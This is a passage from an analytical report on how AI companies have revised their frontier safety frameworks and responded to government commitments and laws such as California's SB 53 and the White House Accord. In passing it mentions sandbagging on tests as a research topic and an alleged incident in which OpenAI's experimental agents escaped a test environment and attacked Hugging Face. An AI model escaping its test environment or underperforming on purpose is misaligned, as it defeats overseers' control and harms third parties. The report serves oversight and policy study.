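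The company's own summaries of its changes vary in detail and completeness. The change log for version 2.0 runs to more than a page and gives a reason for most changes, while the log for version 3.0 consists of two sentences and a link to a blog post. In the log for version 2.1, Anthropic recorded that it had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, but the summary on its website described the same version as "minor updates" and left that change out.

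### A missed deadline and a narrower security standard

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had changed its tests of how well models act on their own, although version 1.0 could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one field, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

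In three of the four cases, Anthropic resolved the problem by changing or clarifying the text. In the fourth, which concerned weak testing techniques, it changed its practice by keeping track of the gaps. The new version extended the evaluation interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates.

Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had made teams rush, so they ran frequent tests instead of improving them. That is a sensible reason based on a year's experience. But the missed deadline can't justify doubling the interval, because a week's grace would have covered the three-day delay. The case for doubling it therefore depends on test quality, and would be more convincing if later evaluations turned out to be more thorough. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the shortfalls.

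The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward because it narrowed a security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied it. The standard protects against theft of the model and is part of AI Safety Level 3, which covers models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Until May 2025, the only insiders it did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put the level 3 safeguards into operation for the first time.

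Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable on 31 March, when the company published version 2.1 without changing the standard. The log records nothing new the company learned in the six weeks between the two versions. An internal security assessment from early May would show whether Anthropic could have met the standard as previously worded.

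### What version 3.0 removed and added

The 2023 policy contained a passage that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 no longer has that sentence.

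Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and in version 3.4 that appendix still requires the company to delay development in two situations. PC Gamer therefore overstated the change when it reported that the company had dropped explicit references to pausing altogether.

The change to the AI research threshold attracted less attention. Version 2.2 had two such thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks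 later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept something close to the higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

With this change, Anthropic gave up an obligation but continued to do some of the work, although judged by its date alone the change is the most suspicious in the nine versions. The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of that announcement.

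Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the text and suggest the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally. In these reports, the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It also promised a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of goals against which it publicly grades itself.

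### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by assessing how its original plan had worked. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds had proved vague in practice. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

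Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the highest security levels alone. RAND, an American research institute, had described its own top standard for protecting models as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a long post that Williams and Freund summarise. He acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He stressed how much effort the level 3 safeguards had taken and said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

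Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, reacted negatively at first and then more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports, although Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their main worry about other companies is that they will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

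The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the rewrite, which is to stay at the front of the industry and set an example. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he interpreted the company's October share prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. In December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. If Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the example they set does not justify encouraging that race for more powerful AI.

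Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing it to build safeguards by making them a condition of training and releasing models. The new goals are explicitly "not hard commitments", so they may have less force. There is little evidence on this so far. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October. That is encouraging, but the company graded the result itself, and one success can't show how it would treat a goal that conflicted with a product launch.

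### From rewording a threshold to declaring it met

Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold twice more after version 3.0. In April it specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold improvement.

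In July the company addressed the case where AI tools make research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down. If the overall pace stays constant or falls, the threshold now doesn't count as crossed, however much the tools contribute. The company reasoned that the threshold should mark the beginning of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might just continue. This is a sensible definition, and it makes the threshold clearer, but it also loosens the rule by making the threshold harder to reach.

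The July wording took effect a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the organisation that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, saw an unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the 15 July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

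Anthropic then changed its position across three versions of its share prospectus, which Zinner compared. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The last two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

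Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone tracking a framework should also compare successive versions of system cards (which describe a model's tests), risk reports and securities filings. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

The declaration supports one of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0. The company had said that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, and it admitted to crossing one less than nine months after relaxing the consequences. The declaration also supports the company's critics, because such an admission now had much lighter consequences. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, stop, or use an exception for competition. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out security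 and monitoring plans, report on them, and submit any heavily redacted risk report on such models to an outside reviewer.

Outsiders can't easily check the basis for the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

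### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones.

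Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The company was doing roughly what the old policy had promised, so comparing only the texts would make its conduct look worse than it was. It would also have misled a forecaster. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus was reasonable in October, but a month later the company slowed down without waiting for its rivals.

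But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a promised one. Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and the conditions for ending it, and can decide differently next time. Nobody outside the company can confirm when training would otherwise have begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

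### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do less. The wording of these clauses is especially important because a single clause can weaken every other promise in the document.

| Framework | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
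| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, after saying so publicly |
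| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its leading rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay as needed to contain the risk, or to match its rivals |

Anthropic's 2024 clause appeared in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that the company let people believe the promise to pause was firmer than it was. Under that clause, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. The 2026 text is more open about the condition, but Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and has to raise them only if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful too.

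Those conditions will rarely hold. One requires Anthropic to have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, but Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to rule it out. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more than it cost the rival, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

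Clauses that allow relaxation can also reinforce each other, because if one company lowers a safeguard in response to a rival, the rival can then cite that lower standard to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment would at least make this visible. Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already create.

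### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through other policies, and added the clause about rivals. It also clarified the risks from autonomous models by dividing them into narrower research topics, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company's list of changes left one out. The new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions of a model (versions given extra training for a particular purpose) unless OpenAI planned to release the model's weights.

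Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, a year before Anthropic did something similar. The September version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, just after OpenAI stopped tracking the related risk of persuasion. Either company's list of risks may therefore not reflect a settled industry view.

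xAI, which makes the Grok models, dropped capability thresholds from its framework just after one of its models had exceeded them, which is worse timing than anything in Anthropic's history. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the company's draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out in August without them. xAI had called the earlier document a draft, so it had not broken an adopted commitment. But to show that it had learned something, it would have needed to explain why the draft thresholds were wrong.

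An expectation can loosen without any amendment, as in Meta's framework. The framework includes a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the model adds something to what people could already do. As other developers release more capable models, people can do more without Meta's, so a model that would have counted as dangerous in 2025 might not count later. OpenAI uses a similar criterion. Comparing two versions of the text would not reveal this change, so an analyst also has to check what the company is measuring its models against.

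### Scoring the texts

Comparing two versions of a framework shows whether a company strengthened or weakened its commitments, but not how strong they were to begin with. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Scores range from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% for each criterion. One researcher scored the three areas concerning risks, another scored how companies organise decisions, and two others checked the results for consistency.

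Anthropic scored highest at 34%, with OpenAI second at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in how companies organised decisions, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could presumably close much of that gap without new science, since appointing a risk officer or an auditor is ordinary practice elsewhere.

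Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies publish change logs with reasons. Anthropic's history suggests that change logs are necessary but not enough, because a company can give a reason that fits a change without explaining its timing.

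The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company can score well while ignoring its own framework, or badly because it hasn't published its excellent practices. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a summary of the model's tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, regardless of the quality of that process, so a company can earn points for a threshold that it has set far too high.

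The ranking depends on these choices too. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, considered a broader range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and doesn't cover version 3.0, the 2026 rewrite. The researchers intend to keep their criteria fixed, so they could score both versions the same way. Version 3.0 might score higher or lower than 2.2, since the researchers mark down discretionary language, which it has more of, and reward transparency, which it improved. A total score could hide these opposing changes, so the scores on individual criteria would be more useful.

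### Telling learning from retreat

The most informative test is to check the company's newest model and its safeguards against the old text. If they would have passed, the company did not need the amendment to comply, and learning is a plausible explanation for the change. If they would have failed, the company has more to explain. For Anthropic, an outside reviewer could ask whether its security in May 2025 met the March wording, and whether its models since February 2026 could do the job of an entry-level researcher.

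A company that has learned something should also be able to point to information it lacked when it wrote the old text. Anthropic can do this for the evaluation interval, because it had a year's experience of rushed tests, and for biological risk, because it had a trial with ambiguous results. Its case is weaker for insider theft. Its case is mixed for competition, because it foresaw in 2023 that a reckless rival might force it to loosen its restrictions, but the political shift against AI regulation came later.

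Experience should sometimes show that a rule was too weak, so a company whose amendments nearly all loosen its own obligations is probably not just learning. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and a category for sabotage in 2026, but the promises it removed would have been more burdensome to keep than most of those it added. What a company does after an amendment also matters. The sabotage reports and the training delay count in Anthropic's favour, because it kept doing things it had stopped promising or had never promised.

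Outside audits of compliance can miss a weakening of a company's commitments. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it has followed its main procedural commitments, but a company that extends a deadline before missing it will pass such a review. To detect the change, an auditor needs both versions of the text. An official who can ask for only one internal document should ask for the assessment the company wrote, before the amendment, of its next model against the old wording.

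## How AI developers respond to expectations set by governments

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, when no government required one. Most other AI companies published theirs only after promising governments in May 2024 that they would. California has since made publication a legal duty for the largest developers, while the White House has gone back to collecting voluntary promises. Researchers have measured how well companies kept the two oldest sets of promises. The evidence on later promises and rules comes from a handful of companies, mostly Anthropic and OpenAI.

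### From promises to law and back to promises

| Expectation | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, later 16 | Soft |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Soft |
| European code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | Soft, but it gives detail to binding duties in the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The largest developers | Law |
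| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Legislation |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Soft, with deadlines in December and January |

The 2023 commitments covered eight subjects, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, they applied only to future models more powerful than any then available. A company that trailed its rivals might therefore never have had to do anything. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's current best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

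At a summit in Seoul the next year, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The UK government, one of the hosts, announced that in extreme cases the companies would not develop or release a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The frameworks were due in February 2025.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a few months after Congress failed to pass a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

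The newest expectation, the Accord, is again voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it asks companies for internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee, but has no enforcement mechanism. The description "morally binding" came from President Trump.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

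Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

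Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average was 23% in the detailed results but 17% in the paper's summary, apparently because Palantir received full marks in the results and none in the summary. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could be credited with sharing non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

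The highest score, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is misleading because half the companies received the marks despite making no models that produce such content. Excluding that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. The scoring was also generous in places, because Wang and colleagues gave a mark for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contrary elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the mark for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

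Some companies claimed credit for activities that the researchers did not count. Meta treated publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both companies offered an existing activity as evidence that they had kept a new promise, which is a mild form of paper compliance.

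The study by Wang and colleagues can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody measured the same indicators before July 2023. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have advertised anyway. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the apparent compliance reflects things companies were already doing when the White House asked for them.

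### Who published a framework after Seoul

In March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, though xAI's framework was still a draft. The other two were Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises.

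Of the six that missed the deadline, IBM instead summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR lists the other four (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) as signatories with no framework, along with two of the companies that joined later.

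In December 2025, METR still counted the same number of companies with published frameworks. No new company had joined the list in the nine months after the deadline, so the deadline seems to have led companies to publish on time or not at all. Companies that already had frameworks kept working on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

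All six Seoul signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published a framework, but only four of the other ten original signatories did. These six also had the highest scores for the 2023 commitments. The association publishes technical reports on how to write and carry out a framework, which may have helped. But its members are also some of the largest developers, with specialist safety staff and models that the promise clearly covers. A company that doesn't build the most capable models may have thought it had little to write about.

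These counts are the best data on the Seoul commitments, but they measure only whether a document exists. The deadline came with no minimum standard for the document's content. SaferAI's low scores for most of the frameworks suggest that a company could keep its promise to publish a framework while committing to little.

### Complying before there was a duty

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and California later built its law, SB 53, around the same kind of document. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a firm complies early because it can get its own methods adopted as the rule and then has little work to redo. A developer without a framework would have to do more to comply with the same law.

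Anthropic published its first framework two years before the law passed, so it can't have been sure of this outcome. It may have wanted to influence future rules, attract staff and customers who care about safety, or manage risks it believed in. The endorsement shows that the company benefited from going first, but not that this was its motive.

Anthropic again acted early after California's AI safety law passed. On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Early compliance by AI developers is well documented, but at only two or three companies.

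### Signs of waiting

OpenAI (2026) published the equivalent document, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It was written to meet both California's law and the European code. If either set of expectations was still unsettled, OpenAI would have had a reason to wait, because preparing one document for both would save work. But OpenAI had published a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023 and may have relied on it during the law's first months. The publication date alone doesn't show that OpenAI was waiting or that it was breaking the law.

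It is just as unclear why some Seoul signatories never published a framework. They may be waiting until a law requires one, or they may have lost interest. If several publish soon after such a law applies to them, with documents too detailed to have been written in a few weeks, waiting will be the better explanation.

When governments postpone a duty, as European lawmakers did with their medical device rules, they can also test why some developers have not yet complied. On the original date, an official could ask every developer whether it had the required document ready. Companies that had finished the document but held it back would be waiting until they had to release it. Those that had not started might lack the staff, or might never have believed the date would hold.

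### Asking for a single federal rule

AI companies often lobby for a single national rule instead of many state ones. In 2025 Meta argued that federal law should override state AI laws, warning that differing state rules would make compliance harder. It also opposed New York's RAISE Act through three industry groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Anthropic also wanted a federal standard, but endorsed a California AI law in the meantime.

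OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that the framework would write state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, into federal law.

A company may ask for a single federal rule because it wants clear rules or because it wants light ones. Its motive is easier to judge from what it would accept in place of the state laws. Overriding those laws without a replacement, as the failed moratorium would have done, makes the rules lighter as well as more uniform, while copying them into federal law mostly makes them uniform. OpenAI's proposal therefore looks more like a request for consistency, while Meta's position fits either motive.

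Lobbying positions can change quickly, however. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In July, its experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August. OpenAI may have learned from the incident that the law was too weak, or it may have wanted to look cooperative while under investigation.

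The companies were trying to change the rules rather than move away from them, so none of this is forum shopping in the strict sense. OpenAI's single document for California and Europe suggests it planned to operate under both sets of rules. Declining to sign the European code is weak evidence of forum shopping, because the AI Act applies whether or not a company signs.

A later release in the EU would be stronger evidence, but data protection law can also delay a product. Britain is a useful comparison because it has similar data protection rules but the AI Act doesn't apply there. If a developer regularly releases models in Britain and the United States on the same day and in the EU months later, the AI Act is a more likely cause than data protection law.

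### What changes when a promise becomes law

SB 53 lets a company decide most of what its framework contains, but the state can punish it for not following that framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The law doesn't create new liability for developers when their models cause harm.

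Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and let companies give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. They also exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's AI safety law, in three model releases since June, including GPT-6 Astra. It alleged that OpenAI had promised to assign each model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, but had not published any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI had instead tested the models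 under its voluntary Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for its hacking ability.

The accusation is plausible but less clear-cut than it sounds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publishing details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. But the company promises to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and the framework sets out none for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers. For biological weapons, the second and third tiers closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the voluntary framework, so a reader could translate one rating into the other.

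OpenAI has a harder time explaining the missing tier for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The Midas Project points out that the voluntary framework has no assessment for this danger, so a rating under it can't replace the missing tier. OpenAI's legal framework does define tiers for loss of control, but the company describes most of them as exploratory.

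Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project and treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe no more than $3 million. A company wouldn't build a $100 million safeguard, like the one in the earlier example, just to avoid a penalty of that size. It might build one to avoid bad publicity or having to hand internal documents to the state.

The law also makes breaking a promise riskier than withdrawing it. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can amend its framework first and publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 on the grounds that developers could no longer abandon their safety commitments "quietly", but the law still allows them to do so openly. The threat of a penalty gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend withdrawing a commitment early, or never including a demanding one in the framework.

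### Enforcement through older laws

A company's safety promises can have legal consequences even without SB 53. On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI signed the White House Accord, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of the Hugging Face investigation. The state sued in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business.

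The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but did not follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims.

If the state wins, developers will learn that a voluntary safety statement can be enforced as a claim about a product. They could respond by doing what they promised or by promising less. Officials could tell which by comparing how specific the companies' published safety statements are before and after the ruling. The case could also strengthen the Accord, because a company that publicly announces new controls and then ignores them would run the same risk.

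### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one framework for legal requirements and another that remains voluntary. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company considers best practice. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements" and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

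Legal caution is an obvious reason for developers to keep ambitious promises out of the framework they publish under the law. The state can penalise them for breaking that framework, and promises in a separate document are easier to withdraw. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, two months after publishing its legal framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its legal framework, and phrases such as "where appropriate" leave the company a lot of discretion.

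The companies give a different reason, which is that the law and their own policies cover different things. Anthropic wants its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ. OpenAI says that, unlike the legal framework, its voluntary one doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, and that it may also define catastrophic risk differently.

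OpenAI's treatment of manipulation supports this explanation. The company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, but a year later it included harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, in its legal framework. Anthropic's description of its own legal framework, which it published for SB 53, doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably added it because of the European code. The change is mainly on paper so far, because OpenAI is still working out how to assess the risk.

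The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI rated its models under its voluntary framework and apparently left out the tiers set out in its legal one. Legal caution alone doesn't explain this, because a cautious company should follow its legal framework more closely than its voluntary one. OpenAI's safety staff may have kept using the document they knew while lawyers wrote another for regulators. Waldman found a similar gap between privacy staff and engineers.

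The companies probably have both motives, and two companies are too few to show which matters more. An official could test this by listing the commitments that appear in only one of the two documents. If the precise and expensive promises on that list are nearly all voluntary, legal caution would explain the difference. If the documents differ mainly in which risks they cover, and are equally precise about the risks they share, the companies' own explanation is more convincing.

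Having separate voluntary and legal frameworks also makes compliance harder to check. A company can cite the voluntary framework when asked about its ambitions and the legal one when asked about its obligations. Regulators should ask for a table that matches each commitment in one document with its counterpart in the other, and should treat any voluntary commitment without a legal counterpart as one the company can withdraw without legal consequences.

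### The Accord's first deadlines

The companies that signed the Accord in September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which some reports list as xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, were not among them. The text had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

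- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The Accord should have little force under the checklist drawn from Parrillo's interviews, because the companies need no approval and face no inspections or penalties. But the December tasks cost little and are easy for reporters to check, and with only six companies involved, any that missed the date would stand out. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. That gives the companies a reason to show that voluntary promises work, but it could also lead them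 to delay expensive controls until they know what the binding version would require.

Most or all of the six companies will most likely announce a team, an auditor and a plan on time. This would be weak evidence of safer conduct, because the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and give the auditor very little to examine. The auditor's access to internal models and records, and its freedom to publish its findings, will be more informative than the date of the contract.

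Some of the tasks may also require no change. Anthropic already commissions a yearly compliance review and might only need to rename the reviewer. Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company "may" ask outside experts for their views, so appointing a standing auditor could be a bigger step for OpenAI. An official who records before 31 December which of the six already have a safety team and an outside reviewer can work out in January what the Accord added.

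## Revising expectations so that firms still comply

The safety standards that six AI companies must set under the White House Accord will probably need revising within months, because the companies' models are improving quickly. Anyone revising such a standard, a government code or a company framework has to decide how often to change it and how much notice to give. They also have to decide how to treat firms that complied with the old text, what to publish, who may comment and who must approve changes that loosen the rules.

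Researchers have rarely compared similar firms under different revision schedules, so there is little direct evidence on these choices. The fullest advice comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019). ACUS made recommendations on policy statements in 2017 and extended most of them to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2019. It relied on research reports, including Parrillo's interviews, so the advice reflects wide experience but not measured results.

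### How often to revise

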